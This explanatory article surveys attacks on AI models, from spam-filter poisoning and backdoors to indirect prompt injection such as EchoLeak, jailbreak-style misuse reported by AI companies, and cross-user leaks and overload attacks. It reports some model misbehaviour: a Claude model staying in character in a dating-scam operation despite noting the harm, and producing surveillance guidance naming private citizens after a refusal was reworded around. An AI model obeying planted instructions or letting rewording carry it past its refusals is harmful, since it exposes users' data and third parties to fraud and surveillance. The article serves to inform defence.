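# Security threats to deployed AI models from outside users, compared with attacks during development

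## How does an attack on a deployed model differ from an attack during development?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training sets a very large collection of numbers, called the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. During the development stage, when the makers gather data, train the model and test it, an attacker who gets into their systems can corrupt the model or steal it. In the deployment stage, the trained model answers requests, and even people with no access to the developer's internal systems can try to interfere with it by sending requests or leaving text where the model will process it.

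The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning, and it is much older than chatbots. *BadNets* (2017), a paper on flaws that an attacker can plant in neural networks, traces the field back to statistical spam filters. Early attackers either wrote messages that would get past the filter or tampered with the mail it learned from, and attackers of large language models have the same two options today.

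### A model's life, and who can touch it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the making of a general-purpose model into six steps. In the first, developers and hired data workers collect text, images and audio from across the internet, then remove duplicates and harmful material. Anyone who has published a web page may have written some of the training data without knowing it.

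In the next stage, pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Far fewer people can access the model during pretraining, namely the developer's staff and, if the developer rents its computing power, the company that supplies it.

The number of people involved grows again in the third step, post-training. This step includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, and methods that reward the model for good answers. It takes a lot of human labour, some of which developers buy from other companies. According to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026), the startup recruits experts in medicine, law and literature to help produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic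 and Meta. Developers typically alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web search or a filter that blocks harmful requests. Sometimes an operator, a business that builds a product on another company's model, does this. After release, members of the public reach the model through a web page or an app, and outside software reaches it through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending requests and receiving answers. Most of these people have query access, which means they can only send requests and see answers.

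In the sixth step, upkeep, developers gather user feedback, fine-tune the model further and connect it to new sources of information. Training therefore continues after release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in practice the steps overlap and repeat.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks by whether they happen during training or after deployment. Training-time attacks are poisoning attacks, in which the attacker either inserts or modifies training examples (data poisoning) or changes the model's parameters directly (model poisoning). Deployment-time attacks target a model that has already finished training. The attacker might craft an input that causes a wrong answer (evasion), or query the model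 repeatedly to infer something about its training data or inner workings.

An attacker's goal is separate from the timing of the attack. Vassilev and colleagues list three goals that apply to every kind of AI system. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. An attack on integrity makes the system perform badly in a way that suits the attacker. An attack on privacy extracts restricted information, which includes the developer's secrets, such as the weights, as well as personal data. Generative models, which produce text or images, add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker wants help that the developer forbids. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, serves this goal.

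An attacker can pursue most of these goals at either stage. Someone who wants a spam filter to pass a particular message can poison the training data or disguise the message. The choice depends on what the attacker can control, and Vassilev and colleagues name six such capabilities for predictive systems (those that classify or score their inputs).

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Stage |
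|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify some of the training examples | Development |
| Label control | Choose the labels on those examples, such as "spam" | Development |
| Source code control | Change the training code or the outside libraries it relies on | Development |
| Model control | Alter the weights | Mainly development; later too, if the developer publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune |
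| Test data control | Alter the inputs that reach the trained model | Deployment |
| Query access | Send requests and see the answers | Deployment |

The entry for labels is a restriction, which Vassilev and colleagues call "label limit", because some attackers can plant examples but cannot control how the defender labels them. For generative models, they give a shorter list: training data control, model control, query access and a new capability, resource control. An attacker with resource control can change a document or web page that the model will read while working for someone else. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in that material.

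Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and its architecture (how its layers of calculation fit together). Few real attackers know this much, and defenders study the case mainly to test a system against the worst possible attacker. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the developer made the model, and may have only query access. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since they go through the interface that ordinary customers use. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. An attacker who can read the weights can design better inputs, even without being able to change anything in the system.

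NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves ordinary computer intrusion to the wider field of cybersecurity. This exclusion matters when comparing the two stages, because an intruder who copies the weights from a server has attacked the development stage in the plain sense of the words, but the theft falls mostly outside NIST's categories.

### One spam filter, attacked twice

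A spam filter is simple enough to show both kinds of attack in full. SpamBayes, a free filter popular in the 2000s, scores each word by dividing the share of spam that contains it by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate mail that contains it. It then corrects the scores of rare words and combines the scores of the most informative words into a score for the whole message, between 0 and 1. By default, it passes messages that score 0.15 or below, marks those above 0.9 as spam, and marks anything in between as unsure.

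Suppose the filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the word "lottery" appears in 300 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones. The word's score is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.01), or about 0.97. A spammer who wants to advertise a lottery has two options.

The first way is to tamper with the training data. The spammer gets 200 lottery messages labeled "legitimate" into the training set. Now 210 of 1,200 legitimate messages, or 17.5%, contain the word, and after retraining the word's score drops to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.175), about 0.63. The attack has changed the filter itself, so the filter will be more likely to let through any later message that mentions a lottery, whoever sends it.

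The spammer's other option is to leave the filter unchanged and write "sweepstake" instead of "lottery". If "sweepstake" was rare in the filter's training data, its score will be unremarkable and the message may get through. "Lottery" still scores 0.97, so this attack doesn't help the next spammer who uses that word.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls attacks during development causative and attacks on a deployed model exploratory, and describes each as a game. The defender chooses a learning method, H, which produces a mail filter, f = H(X), from training data X. The outcome depends on the errors f makes on a second set of messages, E. An exploratory attacker influences only E, while a causative attacker also influences X and therefore f. Both kinds of attack break an assumption of many learning methods, that the data a system meets in use will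 resemble its training data. Mislabelled mail makes the training data unrepresentative, and reworded mail makes the data in use differ from what the system trained on.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested how much of the training data an attacker must control, using the SpamBayes filter and a weaker attacker than the one above. Every planted message entered training correctly labeled as spam, so the attacker could only try to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that its owner would give up on it. This took 101 messages in a training set of about 10,000. That 1% somewhat understates the scale of the attack, because the planted messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the genuine mail combined, which an alert administrator could hardly miss.

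A theoretical result falls in the same range. Kearns and Li proved in 1993, as Barreno and colleagues recount, that an attacker who freely controls a fraction β of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from reducing its error rate to ε once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 1%, that is just under 1% of the examples. The theorem implies that the more accurate a system has to be, the smaller the share of corrupted examples that can keep it from reaching that accuracy. It concerns the worst case, so it can't be used to estimate how much corrupted data it would take to poison a modern language model.

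Attackers who knew more about the victim's mail needed fewer words to attack SpamBayes, as the white-box and black-box labels would suggest. An attacker who knew only the language of the mail had to use a whole dictionary's worth of words. One who wanted to block a single expected email, such as a competitor's bid, needed far fewer if they could guess some of the words in it. In tests by Nelson and colleagues, an attacker who planted 300 messages and guessed 30% of the target email's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the emails tested.

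Spammers use both kinds of attack. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's defences against abuse, describes advanced spammer groups that tried to corrupt Gmail's training data by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google counted at least four large attempts to do this between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Other senders targeted the deployed filter by padding their messages with reputable material that the recipient never saw.

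An attacker needs only an email account to try to get a reworded message past a spam filter, but poisoning the filter requires some way to influence its training data. That access may be just as public, as Gmail's "not spam" button was, but the defender can restrict it. Bursztein recommends capping how many examples any one user can contribute and testing each retrained filter on a fixed set of known cases before it goes live.

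Timing favours the attacker at deployment. A spammer with a test account can find out immediately whether a rewording worked and try again if it did not. A poisoner has to plant mail before the filter retrains, and the effort is wasted if the spam campaign starts before the filter has learned from that mail. Barreno and colleagues call this the main limitation of the method. The poisoner also may not find out whether the defender used the planted mail or discarded it. However, the attacker at deployment has to keep probing in view of the defender, who can limit the number of attempts and reveal as little as possible in response. Rewording can also make the spam less effective, since a heavily disguised advertisement sells less.

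Poisoning has a more lasting effect on a model than an attack after deployment. The corrupted filter keeps misjudging mail until somebody notices, removes the bad examples and retrains it. For SpamBayes that might take a week, if its owner retrained weekly. For a general-purpose model, pretraining alone takes weeks or months, so a fault from that step could be very expensive to remove at its source. A successful malicious request to a deployed model doesn't change the weights, so the next user gets the same model as before. However, the attacker can reuse wording that works until the developer blocks it, and blocking it doesn't undo any leak of information.

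### Where the line blurs

Attacks through Gmail's "not spam" button don't fit neatly into either deployment or development. The spammers used a finished product through the same interface as everybody else, but they were attacking the next round of training. Any developer that trains models on its users' feedback is exposed to the same kind of attack.

Backdoor attacks span development and deployment. A backdoor is misbehaviour that an attacker builds into a model during training and that appears only when a request contains a chosen trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as the only attack in the literature on predictive systems that requires control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use. A poisoning attack with no trigger also usually does its damage after deployment. For example, an attacker can start an attack on availability during training, but users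 typically feel the effects only once the system is running.

Some developers also sell a service that fine-tunes a copy of the model on examples a customer uploads, which gives the customer some control over the model without access to its weights. Developers that publish their weights give outsiders much more control, since anyone who downloads them can retrain the model. In both cases, outsiders gain a kind of control after release that the SpamBayes attackers could get only by tampering with the training set.

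A model's release can be hard to date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes external deployment, to customers or the public, from internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model for its own purposes. A model deployed internally answers requests and may handle confidential material, but outsiders have no account through which to reach it. The deployment stage has therefore begun for a malicious employee but not for a member of the public.

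### When is not who

Recent incidents do not divide neatly into attacks by insiders during development and attacks by outsiders on deployed models.

Mercor confirmed a breach in April 2026. A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect applications to AI services, and Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. Nolan reported that the data may have included customers' datasets and details of their unreleased projects, though the reports were unconfirmed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. The hackers did not need to work at an AI developer or send requests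 to a model to threaten material from the development stage. According to public accounts, they copied data but did not alter it, but someone who can copy a supplier's files may well be able to change them.

Insiders also attack training. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, dismissed an intern for "maliciously" interfering with the training of a model in a research project, Fox Business reported in *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project*. In a statement covered by the South China Morning Post, the company said its commercial projects and large language models were not harmed.

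An insider can also tamper with a model that is already in public use. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and streaming services. xAI said an employee had bypassed its code review process and made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reported that the change was made at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on a Wednesday. Limits on what customers may ask would not have prevented this. xAI responded by publishing Grok's standing instructions and promising new checks to stop employees from changing them without review.

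## What forbidden uses do outsiders make of deployed models?

Someone who misuses a language model usually wants it to work well, unlike a spammer who disguises a message so that a filter will make a mistake. The model writes working code or fluent Spanish, as its developer intended, and the harm falls on third parties, such as a company that loses its customers' records or a person who pays to chat with someone who doesn't exist. Some misuse requires a jailbreak, but many requests look like ordinary work and give the model no reason to refuse.

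Most of the public evidence on misuse comes from the companies that run the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include hacking, fraud, propaganda, surveillance, weapons design and biological research, and attempts by rival developers to copy Anthropic's model, Claude. OpenAI and Google publish similar reports several times a year.

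Anthropic gets leads on misuse from automated detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Investigators then review the activity, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts. They also use their findings to improve the company's safeguards, and sometimes share those findings with governments and other companies.

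### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much more someone achieves with a model than they would without it. Anthropic assesses it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. In one of its cases, criminals took sign-in tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using other software) did nearly all the work.

The best way to measure uplift is to have similar people attempt the same task with and without the model. Nobody can do that with a real espionage campaign, so the investigators count victims, hours and stolen records, then estimate how many skilled people the work would have needed without the model. The counts come from records, but the estimate is an informed opinion that outsiders have little to check against.

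Anthropic compares an actor who has AI with one who has none. For a developer deciding whether to restrict a particular model, the better comparison is between that model and whatever the actor would use instead. The difference could be much smaller if a competitor's model is nearly as good.

### Hacking: from advice to action

The most capable group in Anthropic's report is a Russian espionage operation tracked as GTG-20006. Anthropic considers it consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian state hacking group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. The hackers used Claude to build and run fake sign-in pages, carry out parts of the break-ins and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also had agents check whether security products detected their malware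 and, if so, rewrite it until it went undetected. Attackers normally lose time when their malware is detected, because they have to build new tools. Anthropic argues that such automation could, at least in theory, reverse this advantage for defenders.

Anthropic cut off the group's access and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners, but it does not explain how it first noticed the operation. Microsoft had described the group's attacks on hotel Wi-Fi users in July, which gives the account some outside support.

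In a second case, one French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Claude helped write the attack tools, including one for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and agents did much of the reconnaissance. The activist then built an anonymously hosted service where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement. The campaign ran for a month on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so its traffic looked like theirs. Anthropic eventually disrupted the campaign, but the activist had already taken at least 12 gigabytes of data.

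These operations differ in how much the model does by itself. At the low end of the range Anthropic describes, the model gives engineering help in conversation. Further along, it runs commands inside a victim's network while a person chooses each target. At the high end, teams of agents attack several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision.

Google's reports show a similar progression. Until January 2025, according to Sandra Joyce, vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, hostile users of its Gemini model mostly wanted productivity gains. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, described malware in active use that alters its own behaviour as it runs. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. According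 to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, by September the company was describing a campaign in which agents took under six hours to break into a cloud system, then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details.

In November, Google announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish, as Otto reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). The system, which Google named "exploit_agent", uses newly published security fixes to create attacks on the software they are meant to protect. Data on one of the attackers' servers suggested that French media, entertainment and education websites were targets. There is little evidence of who did it. Google relied on Russian-language comments in the code and did not name a group or a state.

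More autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm. In Anthropic's cases, people still generally chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, and a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Most of the methods were familiar, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched software. However, the attacks became cheaper, and Anthropic expects this to make it worthwhile for criminals to go after victims they would once have ignored.

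### Fraud

A China-based app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas talking with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy credits to continue. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time. The studio also hired real people, roughly one for every three personas, to make the video calls that a chatbot couldn't.

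The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the money-making scheme. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used for smaller jobs, such as editing profile pictures.

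In this case, the model talked to the victims, at a scale that would otherwise have required a large staff. Many scams still rely on human operators who use a model as one tool among several. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covers an operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance, fake-investment and fake-police scams. OpenAI banned the accounts and blocked new registrations.

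### Influence operations

Influence operations try to manipulate public debate, usually while hiding who is behind them. Investigators grade them on the Breakout Scale, from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six.

Anthropic traced one operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news websites, with political slants that varied with the audience and, apparently, the client. Almost no real people seem to have responded, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had a much more modest set-up but reached Category Four. The operator used Claude to turn pro-Russian talking points into scripts for a local FM station, which provided an audience that the websites lacked. Anthropic reviewed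 and removed the account after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that had traced the station's funding to the Russian mercenary company Wagner.

OpenAI's latest case supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian group that ran a sham research centre in Latin America, largely to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the highest level of any it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. It also used the model to create fake leaked documents, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), but much of what the centre published seems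 to have been original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. An operation's reach is therefore a poor measure of what the model added to it.

### Biological research

Anthropic published five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The evidence is harder to interpret than in the hacking cases, because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. The company does not name the countries or institutions involved, or claim that the scientists meant harm.

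In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers, a program that flags suspect requests, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, to be hosted by a military institute, would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and informed governments and other AI developers. The platform's operator returned within days and later routed biology requests to other companies' more permissive models.

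Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher had to use Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from its weakest class. Anthropic judged that they gave limited help, mostly clerical. In a third case, the much stronger Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not stop it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. In the last two cases, on venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through because it is designed to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons.

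Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that state-linked researchers who do sensitive work want its models and will hide to get them, but it does not claim that Claude has brought a biological attack closer. The cases roughly support this conclusion and also show a model saving scientists time on paperwork and planning, but none shows that anyone made a weapon.

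### What the reports leave out

Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. Readers therefore can't infer from them how common misuse is, and nobody knows how many operations went unnoticed.

The cases that come to light probably over-represent careless people. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but then repeatedly named their own institutions in conversation with Claude. Someone who splits a project into separate, dull requests is harder to spot. Anthropic says this was true of a Russian buyer who used Claude to get around trade controls, because each price enquiry looked routine. A provider also can't see what people do with models on their own computers. The "exploit_agent" system combined leading commercial models with others that its operators hosted themselves. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a phone surveillance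 system covering some 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system ran on local models, so banning the account did not affect it.

Providers also have interests that could shape how they report misuse. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the threat alongside a Google product that defends against it. Anthropic concludes from its biological cases that companies should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users, a policy it favours for its own models. It also reports that it found no misuse of its most powerful models apart from one case of copying by a rival, which is good publicity. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* exposed accounts, probably Chinese, that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI called the underlying debate legitimate, but it builds data centres and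 has a stake in the outcome.

None of this means that the companies invented their cases. Some of the details are embarrassing for them. Anthropic admits that Claude refused to help with a Chinese police report on potential troublemakers and then, after some rewording, produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Outside groups have also corroborated several of the actors' identities. The weakest part of the companies' accounts is the estimate of how much the models helped the actors, because the conversations behind it remain private.

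### How much did the actors gain?

Some of the best evidence for scepticism comes from AI providers. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described actors who added AI to their existing methods "rather than building new workflows around AI". Four months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that such actors still typically combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Most of the propaganda in Anthropic's report drew little or no genuine response. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket, test-fired one, and returned within hours to ask why it had apparently failed. Even in hacking, much AI output is useless. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most did not work.

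The hacking cases of 2026 are the strongest counterevidence. The Russian spies who had AI agents rebuild their malware had organized their work around AI, which OpenAI's investigators had not seen a year earlier. The French-speaking activist ran a campaign that, in Anthropic's judgement, would previously have needed a team. Google's evidence is useful because it draws partly on investigations of break-ins, not only on the use of its own model. Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is consistent with AI speeding up the search for flaws, but the count doesn't separate flaws that attackers found with AI from the rest, and better detection could account for some of the increase.

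The sceptics have a stronger case about propaganda than about hacking, probably because the two were limited by different things. A propagandist can use a model to produce thousands more articles but still has to find readers. Hackers were often limited mainly by a shortage of skilled labour, and an agent can supply some of that directly.

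## How can outsiders turn a deployed model against its users or operator?

The account holder can also be the victim of an attack. In indirect prompt injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. The attacker doesn't need an account to do this. Outsiders can also harm users and operators by reading their conversations, overloading the service or running up their bills.

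### Why a model confuses data with instructions

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and the web page an agent has just opened, and the model calculates its next words from all of it. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give priority to the operator and the user. However, the markers are tokens too, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow a command in the wrong part of the input, such as the web page.

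Databases once had a similar flaw, which let text typed into a web form run as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data to the database separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made this comparison in December 2025 and warned that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data.

It can also be unclear which instructions in a document the model should follow. A programmer who asks an agent to fix the fault described in a bug report wants it to follow some of the report's instructions. The agent clearly should not follow a request in the report to copy the company's passwords, but it has to work this out from the meaning of the text.

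If a chatbot has no tools and no private data, an injection can do little more than spoil its answer. An agent that can read private data and act for its user is much more exposed. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text asking for a month of internal messages. An attacker could send it to a thousand inboxes and wait for agents to summarise them. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a study of such attacks, points out that the attacker can't control whether or when an agent reads the planted text.

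An attack can last longer when an agent has memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document found in a routine search could corrupt an agent's stored notes and affect an unrelated task weeks later. In one experiment it covers, attackers who could only query an agent planted entries in its memory 98.2% of the time. None of the benchmarks in the survey, which covers work up to April 2026, tested for attacks that persist across sessions.

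### EchoLeak

In early 2025 the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. An outsider could exploit the flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, by emailing hidden instructions to an employee. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer the employee's question, the instructions could make it collect confidential material and send it to the attacker. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak as an example of data theft that requires no action by the user.

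The flaw arose because Copilot handled outside mail and internal files together, and because its answers could make the employee's software contact an outside address automatically. Anything Copilot could retrieve for the employee could have been exposed. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no affected customers.

The fix blocked one way of leaking data, but other products have had similar problems. In August 2026 Atlassian fixed a flaw that let a single crafted link make its Rovo assistant leak company data, according to *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026). A month later, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported weaknesses that exposed customer records through Salesforce's agents. In December, *Hackers build zero-click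 attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described three related methods of stealing data through Copilot. Criminals are also developing tools for this kind of attack, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent large contest with published results. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran the contest for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer by mouse and keyboard. The attacker controlled part of one item that the agent read, such as an email or a file. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful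 action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply.

Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. The success rate was 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% against Moonshot's Kimi K2, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

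These figures probably overstate the danger of any single attempt in the real world. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to guess or find out. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. They also found that one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that models from different companies share a weakness.

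All 13 models are fairly old. Newer ones are hard to compare because developers publish different tests. In mid-2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported injection results for four kinds of agent use, OpenAI reported a score for one, and Google reported none. Gray Swan's later benchmark, built from attacks in its contests, allows some comparison. Anthropic's safety report for its Claude Fable 5.1 model gives results from a version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Within 15 attempts, attackers had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and a 9.2% chance against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. For most of the other companies' models, the chance was between 24% and 53%.

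Anthropic also used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained against earlier Claude models on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario.

| Model | Chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts, benchmark | Coding scenarios in which Shade succeeded, out of 40 | The same, with injection detectors on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 31 | 18 |
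| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 31 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 27 | 11 |

Fable 5.1 did best on the benchmark, but against Shade without detectors it did no better than its predecessor and worse than Opus 5. Shade succeeded in only seven scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5 without detectors. A low score on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do against an attacker who has practised on the task. Scores also depend on which attacks are in the set. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5's attack success rate at release as 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 4.8% on the larger set that Anthropic used later.

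Newer models do not always resist injections better. In *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark of agents doing 40 tasks, attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

Gray Swan has since held what Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes as its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from one of the contest's sponsors, the contest targets agents together with the software that surrounds them in real products. Its results should therefore be a better guide to the risk customers face.

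### Leaks between users

Answering a request doesn't change a model's weights, so leaks between users usually come from the surrounding software, which stores conversations and sends each answer to the right person. In March 2023, with no attack involved, a bug in a software library that ChatGPT used let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed payment details for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period.

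Outsiders can also look for data that a company has left exposed by mistake. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it.

Caching can cause a subtler leak. Providers often save part of their work on one request so they can answer a similar one faster. If users share a cache, an unusually quick reply can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu and colleagues detected caches shared between customers at seven providers, including OpenAI. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this, but the provider then has to repeat some work.

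### Overload attacks and stolen accounts

An overload attack makes a model slow, unavailable or expensive to run. The simplest kind floods the service with traffic. This seems to have happened to ChatGPT in November 2023, when OpenAI blamed periodic outages on traffic that looked like such an attack. Language models are also vulnerable because some requests take far more computing time than others. A model produces its answer one token at a time, so even a short question can take a long time to process if it leads to a long answer.

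Shumailov and colleagues, in *Sponge Examples* (2021), designed inputs that raised the energy consumption of vision and language models by a factor of 10 to 200. Attackers can also increase a model's computation through documents it reads for someone else. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar and colleagues planted distracting problems in web material and slowed reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, by up to 46 times. The answers stayed correct, so a user might notice only the delay, while the operator paid for the extra computation. Both results come from experiments and don't show how common such attacks are in practice. Operators can cap answer length and spending per account, but a tight cap also cuts off customers with difficult problems.

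A thief with stolen credentials can leave the victim with the bill. The French-speaking activist described earlier used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. In 2024 the security company Sysdig investigated thieves who used stolen cloud accounts to run language models. It estimated that a victim could face costs of more than $46,000 a day in the worst case, if the thieves used as much as the account allowed. Spending limits and short-lived keys reduce the loss, but a spending limit can also shut down a legitimate product on a busy day.

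### Defences and what they cost

Developers have tried to train models to ignore injected instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company built to find weaknesses it could then train its models to resist. However, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

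Another approach is to limit what an agent may do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three powers: reading untrusted material, reaching private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. It recommends that an agent working without human supervision have at most two of them in any one session. Under this rule, an assistant that reads outside mail alongside confidential files could draft replies but could not send them without human supervision, which many customers buy agents to avoid.

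Operators can also separate trusted from untrusted text. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Microsoft labels outside material so that the model can recognise it, a technique called spotlighting. This takes little effort, but it depends on the model following the labels.

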